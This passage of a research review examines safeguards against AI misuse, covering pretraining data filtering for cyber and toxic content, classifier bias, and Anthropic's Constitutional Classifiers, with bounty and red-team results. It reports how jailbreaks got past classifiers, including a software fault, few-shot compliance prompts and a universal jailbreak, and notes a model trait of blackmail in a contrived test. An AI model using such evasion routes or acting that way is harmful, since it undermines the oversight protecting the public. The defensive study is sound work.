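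The parts of a hacking skill are spread throughout permitted material. To remove them all, a developer would have to remove material on debugging, which would make the model a poor programmer. The virology facts that the *Deep Ignorance* filters targeted, by contrast, come from few documents, and a model can seldom work them out from anything else.

Moonshot's test probably exaggerates this contrast. It gives the model the source code and a hint, so the model needs to know less about the flaw beforehand. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* also had little effect when the prompt supplied the missing information. Filtering might have had a larger effect if the model had to find the flaw unaided or recall how a particular protection works.

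The small effect could have other causes. The filter may have missed a lot of security text, which is hard to separate from ordinary programming advice, and the later training may have taught the model to use security knowledge it already had from pretraining. Moonshot could test these explanations by filtering the pretraining data too and keeping the rest of the training the same, though this would be very expensive at 2.8 trillion parameters.

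Researchers at Google DeepMind have also found that unwanted behaviours can survive filtering. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini picked up in supervised fine-tuning from answers written by another model, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, removing the prompts from the training data did not remove these traits, but having a different model write the answers to them did. The remaining answers evidently carried the traits too, although Engels and Nanda don't yet know which features of the data were responsible. These traits are habits of behaviour, so the mechanism may have little to do with hacking skill. The practical difficulty is the same, because developers can't find the material to remove by looking for examples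 of the unwanted behaviour or skill.

### What the British tests can and cannot settle

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of the released model on three cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, and that neither completed the hardest range.

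*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports results on three test ranges. On the first, where the attacker starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps, K3.1 Pro finished 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 finished 2. On the second, where the attacker starts outside with no password, K3.1 Pro finished once in 10 attempts and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. Both models failed all 12 attempts on the third, which had no known route in. GPT-6 Astra, a newer closed model, solved that range in every run it completed.

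There were too few attempts to tell whether one model is somewhat better than the other. The ranges were also easier than a real target in some ways, since nobody was defending the networks and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms.

These tests can't isolate the effect of the removal. Mythos 5 comes from another company and differs from K3.1 Pro in size, data and training, so comparing them doesn't show how K3.1 Pro would have done with the security material left in. AISI would have needed to test the version Moonshot trained with the material included to find that out. AISI also didn't test exploit development, the skill that Moonshot measured. The filter could have had a large effect on network attacks and a small one on exploit development, or the reverse.

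The tests do show how capable the model remained. Five months earlier, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had tested Kimi K3 on an older range with 32 steps. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The ranges differ, so the scores don't measure the improvement directly, but K3.1 Pro was clearly much closer to a recent closed model than K3 had been.

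They also expose a weakness in Moonshot's principle of staying behind closed models. AISI disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 to measure what it could do. Public users normally get a closed model with its safeguards on, so they may never have had access to the full ability that Moonshot takes as its limit. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. An open model months behind a closed one can therefore still give attackers something new. AISI treats the delay as a warning period before the same abilities become available without a closed developer's protections. In July it estimated the delay at four to seven months, and K3.1 Pro arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5.

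### Fine-tuning the skill back in

Maier's account of Moonshot's release post mentions no test of whether fine-tuning on security material would restore the removed capability. That omission would normally be serious for a model whose weights anyone can modify, but it matters less here because, on Moonshot's test, an attacker would have only 9.5 points to recover and could use the remaining 81% without any fine-tuning.

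The question would matter more if a future removal went deeper. Security material is much easier to find than suitable text on virology, since researchers publish flaws so that others can fix them. A program can also check whether an exploit worked. The main obstacle would probably be the cost of training a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, which would stop most individuals but not a well-funded group.

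### Did another company's classifiers filter Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 was weak at writing exploits when it came out. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of turning a known flaw into a working attack, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. This result is separate from the 33.3% K3 scored on Moonshot's own test. TechInformed reports that on 41 tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, while the best comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average.

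The news site The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain this. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training its models on the outputs of Anthropic's. Anthropic uses classifiers to screen Claude's exchanges, so training data taken from Claude's answers would contain a lot of good code and few exploits. If that is what happened, Anthropic's output classifiers also filtered a competitor's training data.

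This conjecture depends on an accusation that may be wrong. OpenAI made a similar accusation about its own models in September 2026, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of Moonshot's involvement. Even if Moonshot learned from Claude, K3 may have been weak for reasons other than a shortage of exploits in Claude's answers.

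K3.1 Pro's results give some reason to doubt that K3 mainly lacked examples of exploits. If it had, more training without security material should have helped only a little, but the score rose from 33.3% to 81%. A simpler explanation is that K3 had not had enough practice at long programming tasks of any kind. Screened answers might still have held K3 back somewhat, just as Moonshot's own removal of security material may have lowered K3.1 Pro's score by a few points.

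## Toxic text: leaving it out or learning from it

Besides limiting hazardous knowledge, developers want to keep models from producing insults and threats. Researchers call such language toxic, which they usually define as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Developers began filtering toxic text out of training data years before they tried to filter out weapons research, but toxicity filtering has had more mixed results.

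Instead of removing toxic text, a developer can keep it but label it, so that the finished model can be steered away from producing similar text. The developer can also rewrite the text, or pair it with explanations and refusals, so that the model learns about the subject without learning to imitate the abuse.

### What removal costs

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text filtered at several thresholds, using toxicity scores from Perspective, a widely used classifier. With stricter filtering, the models wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning for that task. The strictest filter removed 39% of the documents and lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7%.

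Some of that loss may come from having less data. But when the researchers removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, question answering improved by 1.7%, and the resulting model was the best at recognising toxicity. One possible reason is that toxic documents tended to score higher for writing quality. Books were among the best-written sources and also the most toxic. Longpre and colleagues advised developers to preserve a model's ability to recognise toxicity during pretraining and deal with any toxic output afterwards.

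Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, had already compared a data filter with an output filter on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Their output filter had the model write up to four continuations of a prompt, and returned the first that a separate classifier scored as almost certainly harmless. If none passed, it returned the least toxic. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 attempts was toxic, according to Perspective:

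| Safeguard | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest data filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Both | 8% | 1% |

The output filter did better than the strictest data filter and left the model unchanged, although writing each reply could take four times as much computation. The data filter kept only 22% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted ordinary web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The two filters worked best together. But the prompts were fixed in advance, so the comparison doesn't show how well either filter would work against someone trying to get around it.

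### Labelling toxic text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, kept all the text and put a label before each sentence, marking it "good" or "bad" according to a toxicity classifier. In this method, called conditional training, the model learns to predict the labels along with the sentences:

L = −Σᵢ log p(cᵢ, xᵢ | c₁, x₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is a sentence and cᵢ its label. To use the model, the developer starts the text with the "good" label, and the model continues with the kind of sentence that followed that label in training. This is an altered training objective, because the model learns which text goes with each label instead of which text is likely overall.

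In models with 124 million parameters, conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was the next most reliable method across the three problems studied, which were toxicity, leaks of personal information and badly formatted code. But the model trained on data filtered for toxicity did worse on a reading test than the ordinary model, while the conditionally trained one did slightly better. Introducing the labels only for the last half or tenth of training was less effective than using them throughout.

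The researchers also had another language model search for prompts that would elicit abusive replies. The model trained to give toxic words a low probability resisted best, but it did very badly on the reading test. The model trained with conditional training also resisted well, although all the models' replies were still becoming more toxic after ten rounds of the search.

Conditional training offers little protection once the weights are public, because anyone running the model can start with the "bad" label instead.

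### Rewriting it, and adding refusals

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested the third approach with 1.7-billion-parameter models. Classifiers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 to put the harmful material in context. For example, it turned a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. It turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into short moral lessons.

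All the models then went through ordinary refusal training, after which they refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests, along with their average score on nine tests of general ability:

| Pretraining data | Complied | General ability |
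|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Pages scored 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | not given |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |

The refusals became slightly less durable when the model was trained on only the safest pages, and more durable with each addition. Maini and colleagues lowered the rate further, to about 8%, with a variant of the labelling method. They scattered a warning tag through unsafe text during pretraining, then had the finished model discard the half of its candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. When they introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%.

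None of this had much effect on average ability, although scores on a trivia test fell from 35.2% to 33.3% with all the rewritten and added material. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in wrongly refused requests, but a later section finds none in a test on 300 harmless prompts.

Refusals and moral lessons directly demonstrate the behaviour the developer wants, so the improvement they bring is not evidence that models benefit from reading toxic text. Similarly, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding invented documents about well-behaved AI improved models' behaviour more than just removing discussion of misbehaving AI did. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers doing something wrong and decides against it. Another follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), tested starting Maini and colleagues' methods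 at different points in pretraining and found no obvious loss of ability from starting earlier.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind WMDP, tested the benefit of toxic text more directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of five percentage points. Every model received the same amount of C4 text, regardless of how many posts were added.

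They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity each time it writes a token. They applied it to 30 of the model's 384 attention heads, at three strengths. Another was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. These are some of the results, with toxicity scored by Perspective from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts:

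| Pretraining data | Correction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| C4 only | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
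| 10% 4chan | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Before correction, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model. After weak steering or preference training, it was less toxic, with almost the same loss on ordinary text. Supervised fine-tuning showed the same pattern, but the difference was under three points on both tests. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models' toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered C4 model.

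The advantage is less clear with heavier steering. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model did similar damage to general ability, as measured by the loss. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic than the C4 model on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Strong steering reduced the 4chan model's ToxiGen score to 2.6 but raised its loss to 3.23, nearly doubling its perplexity on ordinary text.

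The preference training results are more relevant to developers, because most already use some form of it. But 10% is a large share of 4chan data. Welbl and colleagues report that about 0.6% of C4 documents are toxic, compared with 4.3% in GPT-2's training data. The models trained with 5% 4chan therefore better indicate what would happen if a developer left toxic text in an ordinary web collection. After preference training, they scored 33.9 and 19.9 on the two tests, still better than the C4 model's scores.

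### Can a model suppress what it barely knows?

Li, Chen and colleagues think toxic text helps because it gives the model a more distinct representation of toxicity. A model has to represent more concepts than it has numbers in its activations, so the directions it uses for different concepts overlap. If v₁, v₂ and so on are these directions, each with length 1, the entanglement of concept i is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i.

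The measure is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If a model was trained on so little abusive text that it represents abuse in nearly the same direction as slang, training it to suppress abuse would also make it worse at slang.

The researchers demonstrated this in a toy model that had to fit twelve concepts into four numbers. A concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and became less entangled as they added examples of it. The evidence from the language models is less direct. Simple classifiers trained on each attention head's activations told toxic statements from harmless ones about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the C4 model. The difference is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads on which the classifiers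 did especially well, and steering uses only the best heads.

Medium and strong steering raised the loss about twice as much in the model with 10% 4chan data as in the C4 model. If toxicity were less entangled with other concepts in the 4chan model, steering should have done less damage to its general ability. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the same nominal strength may shift the activations further in a model that represents toxicity more strongly. But the results fit a stronger representation of toxicity at least as well as a less entangled one.

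*Safety Pretraining* only partly supports the explanation. The model trained on the safest pages learned to refuse as well as the others, so it had evidently learned enough about harm for refusal training to work. Its refusals were less durable, as the explanation might predict, but the difference was five percentage points between two models. Adding rewritten pages gave better results than leaving the original pages in, so a model may need training text about harmful subjects but not the abuse itself.

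O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on two of the assistant models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. After up to 1,218 steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. It was much more vulnerable to prompts that began with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Circuit breaking worked on these models, but training them on incompetent answers to harmful requests did not.

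This is some of the evidence for their view that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities. A few examples in a prompt can't teach a model virology, but they can easily show it that it is supposed to comply. Filtering also doesn't remove the general habit of answering requests, because assistant training deliberately teaches it. Harmful requests often lack the unfamiliar words that seemed to help models refuse medical questions in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. O'Brien and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently from these small ones.

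Li, Chen and colleagues also tested resistance to attack, using an automated search for prompts that would draw out harmful answers. With strong steering, the search succeeded against the C4 model on 46% of 200 requests and against the model with 10% 4chan data on 38.5%. This difference of 15 requests could be due to chance. Without steering, the search succeeded on at least 80% of requests against both models.

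### Whose text the classifier flags

Filtering, labelling and rewriting all depend on a classifier to decide what is toxic, and toxicity classifiers make more mistakes on text by and about minorities. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces this to the labelled examples that classifiers learn from. Annotators are often unfamiliar with African-American English and mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are common in the toxic examples, and classifiers learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

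These classifiers therefore violate equalised odds, and word lists have the same problem. The original version of C4 excluded every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, which included "sex", according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that this list is known to disproportionately remove African-American English. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods they found. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also worsened the underrepresentation of groups vulnerable to discrimination in the data.

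Filtering training data can create a disparity between groups in a model that had almost none. Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors about equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised the loss more for text about the women. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, but filtering worsened its predictions about that group most. Filtering also widened an existing gap in loss between African-American English and the English more typical of white Americans.

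Biased classifiers can also distort measurements of how well detoxification works. After the strictest filtering, 30% of the outputs that Perspective scored as probably toxic contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the high-scoring outputs from heavily detoxified models to be harmless. Li, Chen and colleagues used Perspective to score toxicity, and the toxic prompts in ToxiGen are about 13 demographic groups. Some of the improvement they measured could therefore come from models learning to avoid mentioning those groups.

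Correcting the model after pretraining doesn't avoid the problem. Xu and colleagues tested four corrections on GPT-2, including one that steers its activations and an output filter that chooses the least toxic of ten continuations. Steering multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. With all four methods, the model was more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English. Xu and colleagues expect labelling methods such as conditional training to have similar biases. Labelling keeps the text in the training data, but a model trained on harmless sentences about gay people labelled "bad" still learns to avoid the subject.

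Unequal errors are especially easy to miss in an output filter. When Welbl and colleagues estimated how much their output filter raised the loss on text about different groups, the increases were all small and similar, between 0.09 and 0.13. But they also proved that this measure can hide severe bias. If a filter lets through at least a share ε of any kind of text, it can raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by no more than

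−(ln ε) / n.

A filter that blocked 99% of passages about women would add at most 0.046 to the loss on a 100-token passage. To find such a bias, a developer has to count how often the filter blocks harmless text about each group.

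## Constitutional Classifiers: checking what goes in and what comes out

Welbl and colleagues did not test their output filter against people trying to get past it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to withstand such attempts. Like post-processing in fairness research, the system leaves the trained model unchanged and acts on the model's output, but it also checks the user's input.

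Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous subject. Sharma and colleagues chose this target because making a weapon takes many steps. A novice who can't check the answers needs reliable help with most of them, so getting one answer by luck is much less useful.

### From written rules to classifiers

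The developers first write a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary English about which content is forbidden and which is allowed. The version for chemical weapons forbids content about obtaining, producing and dispersing restricted chemicals, but allows topics such as common medicines, school chemistry and the chemistry of baking.

A language model without refusal training then writes requests on the topics in both lists, along with answers. The researchers discard any refusals and create more examples by translating the rest, paraphrasing them and combining them with known jailbreaks. They also add harmless conversations collected from contractors.

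Training the classifiers on examples of allowed content as well as harmful content improved robustness by over 40% in one test. This is probably because the developers have to keep false alarms below a set rate. A classifier that often mistakes baking for weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold to stay below that rate, so it misses more attacks.

Both classifiers are language models that the researchers fine-tuned on these examples. The input classifier reads everything the user has sent. The output classifier gives a new score after every token of the reply, so the system can stop a reply partway through. Waiting for the full reply would be simpler, but users expect to see text as the model writes it. If y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, training the output classifier minimises

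L = λ · L_text + Σₜ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | x₁, …, xₜ)).

Here x₁, …, xₜ are the first t tokens of the reply, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is small when the predicted probability p is close to y. The classifier therefore learns to predict from an unfinished reply whether the whole reply will be harmful. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. It keeps the classifier from drifting too far from the language model it started as. During training, p changes gradually from the score at token t to the highest score so far, which matches how the system works, since a single high score ends the reply.

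The system may stop a reply too late. A later version blocked 96.7% of about 10,000 replies to attempted jailbreaks, but in 117 cases the user would already have seen something harmful.

### Thousands of hours of attacks on a prototype

Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to attack the system, and about 183 actively took part. They had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. A language model marked each answer for key information and counted it as a success if it scored at least half as many marks as an unguarded model's answers. Anthropic told the participants how the system was built and, for most of the programme, which of their answers had passed.

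They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports. Many answers seem to have scored highly by exploiting flaws in the marking more than flaws in the classifiers, so they were probably less useful than their scores suggest.

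One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply. Anthropic could fix this easily, though a safeguard inside the weights doesn't fail this way.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. A classifier that refuses this much can resist attacks far more easily than one that users would tolerate, so the red-teaming is weak evidence of how well a usable version would do.

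Sharma and colleagues estimated what the result might mean for a real weapons project. They assumed that a detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step and a half-detailed one gives 50%. Based on the best participant, they supposed that an attacker gets detailed answers for 60% of steps and half-detailed ones for the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77,

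compared with 0.95 without the classifiers. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls by a factor of (0.95 / 0.77)⁵⁰, or about 36,000. (Their own simulation gives a median of about 100,000.)

They present this only as an illustration, and it depends heavily on the assumption that one failed step ends the project. If the attacker can recognise a failed step and try it once more, the chance of completing each step rises to about 0.90 with the classifiers and 0.998 without them, and the factor drops from 36,000 to about 190.

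### Fewer refusals, and a bill for reading

To make a more practical version, the researchers wrote a constitution covering only chemical weapons, expanded its allowed list and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested this version with 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts, using methods left out of the training examples. With the classifiers, the model blocked 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% when it relied on its refusal training alone.

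Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations the researchers tested. The true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

Wrongful blocks also fall mostly on working chemists, which the average doesn't show. The classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of real chemistry questions that the model would have answered. They wrongly flagged 26% of a set of chemistry questions written for graduate-level experts, compared with 1.5% of ordinary school and college questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the mistakes come partly from not understanding the chemistry.

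The system increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Nearly all of this came from reading inputs, because the average request, including the earlier conversation and any attached documents, was about 19,300 tokens long. The average reply was about 600 tokens, or about 3% of what the classifiers read.

### Judging the exchange as a whole

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attacked a similar system set to a practical refusal rate, and it did worse than the prototype. Participants submitted 695,000 queries and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the attacks answered all eight, and took 27 hours to discover on average. (In a plainer summary of the work, Anthropic mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug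 bounty on the first system.)

Two of the attack methods that got past the classifiers also made the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied them to a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from its normal 74% to 32% with one method and 49% with the other. Because the loss varied so much, they expect that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

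The system examined the request and the reply separately. This was one weakness, because a reply can look innocent when only the request reveals what it is about. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which first checks the request and then keeps checking the reply together with the request as the model writes. This required no special training because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

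Testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against the new system, less than half the earlier rate. One of them, which took 100 hours to find, got the model to answer all eight questions. But the exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers, because a larger model now had to process the replies.

### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running the large classifier on all of them wastes computation. Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it. The small classifier screens every exchange and passes on about 10% of them, and only the large one can block a reply. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little more computation but doesn't inconvenience the user, so the researchers could set the small classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast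 majority of known attacks.

Computation fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone. Updating the large classifier and the software around it had already given a threefold reduction, and the two-stage design reduced computation by a further factor of about 1.8. The small classifier accounted for 77% of the remaining computation because it had to read every exchange.

### Probes on the model's own activations

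The guarded model has to read every exchange anyway, and its activations already contain a lot of information about the text. A probe is a very simple classifier that uses these activations. At each token t it calculates

zₜ = w · aₜ + b,

where aₜ is the list of the model's activations at that token, taken from all its layers, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b. A high zₜ means that the exchange looks harmful. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

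A probe trained with one label for each whole exchange works poorly on a reply that is still being written, because harmful and harmless exchanges often begin the same way. If half the exchanges with a certain opening turn out to be harmful, this training pushes the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm at that opening, although nothing in it is harmful yet.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not trigger a refusal. They also gave each position in an exchange a weight in the loss of

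exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ),

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. A position with a score of 3 gets about 150 times the weight of one with a score of −2. In a harmful exchange, training therefore concentrates on the part that looks harmful and largely ignores the innocent opening. In a harmless exchange, it concentrates on whatever came closest to a false alarm.

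On about 7,000 stored attacks, the probe did almost as well as the separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose how to weight the two scores on the same data they used for testing, which usually makes a result look better than it is. However, weighting the scores equally worked nearly as well.

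Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker has more control over what a model writes than over its internal activations. This is plausible, but the red-teaming can't confirm it because attackers faced the probe and the separate classifier together. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that a filter much weaker than the model it guards cannot always tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

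### The four systems compared

In the final version, the probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two scores. These are the results for all four systems, with computation relative to the older design:

| System | Computation | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
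| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The fall in computation is large and easy to measure. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses about 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, which removes most of the objection that output classifiers are too expensive.

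The evidence on robustness is weaker, because testers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the three newer systems. Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust of the four, with one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, or an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. At the two-stage system's rate, testers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many queries, and they would find one or none about half the time. The combined counts are better evidence that the newer approach helps, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries for the three newer systems and 13 in 695,000 for the older design. This comparison is also imperfect, because the systems guarded different models and the researchers changed the questions and payments partway through.

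A bounty also attracts only some of the people who might attack a system. No participant found a universal jailbreak that got fully detailed answers from either the two-stage system or the final one, but experts outside the programme found one for the two-stage system, with considerable effort and automated tools. All these tests come from the company that built the classifiers, and an outside group with more time might get further.

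Anthropic says refusals dropped by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic. Most of that drop came before the new design, since the older design in the table refused only 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two systems in the middle of the table.

### Four hundred false alarms for each harmful request

The 2025 results make it possible to redo the earlier calculation of how many blocked requests are harmful, this time with a real system's error rates. As an illustration, suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful. This number is invented, because nobody has published the real one. Suppose also that the classifiers catch 95% of harmful requests and block 0.38% of harmless ones, as in the 2025 tests. Out of 100,000 requests, they would block on average

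99,999 × 0.0038 ≈ 380 harmless requests and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 harmful ones,

or about 400 harmless requests for each harmful one. At the newer refusal rate of 0.05%, and still assuming that the classifiers catch 95%, the ratio would be about 53 to 1.

The classifiers are still worth using, because a wrong refusal usually wastes only a few minutes of someone's time, while a harmful request that gets through might contribute to a mass killing. But if only one blocked request in 400 is harmful, a company can't reasonably ban a user or call the police because of a single flag.

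Repeated flags on the same account are better evidence of misuse than a single flag, but less so for people whose work resembles the forbidden subject. At the 26% rate, a chemist who asks ten expert questions would trigger two or three false alarms. To tell the chemist from an attacker, a company would have to store the conversations and review them.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic put a broader set of classifiers on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. They check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. When they detect either, the system passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

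A false alarm does less harm when a weaker model still answers the question, so Anthropic can accept more of them. At launch, the system sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough for a model that could help a well-funded group with advanced research.

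Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside group tried harmful requests about cyberattacks with 30 publicly known jailbreak methods, and the model complied with none of the requests. That test used single requests, so it didn't cover attacks that build up over a conversation.

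Three days after the release, the US government restricted foreigners' access to the model. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make it identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities reliably, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that by the end of June a new classifier blocked the method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

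Anthropic had expected some small breaches of this kind. As a safety margin, it sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only material that was unlikely to do harm anyway. This makes the system safer, but it also blocks people whose legitimate work falls inside the margin.

In August, Anthropic reduced the margin for biology. It rewrote the constitution with advice from experts, described the harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model as a result. Patients could now ask about laboratory results, and students could ask about coursework. The system still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so researchers in those fields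 needed special access to get the full model's help.

By November, the classifiers were delaying releases. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Classifiers can fall short of the required standard without getting worse, because each stronger model gives attackers more to gain and leaves less room for mistakes.

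### What depends on keeping the weights

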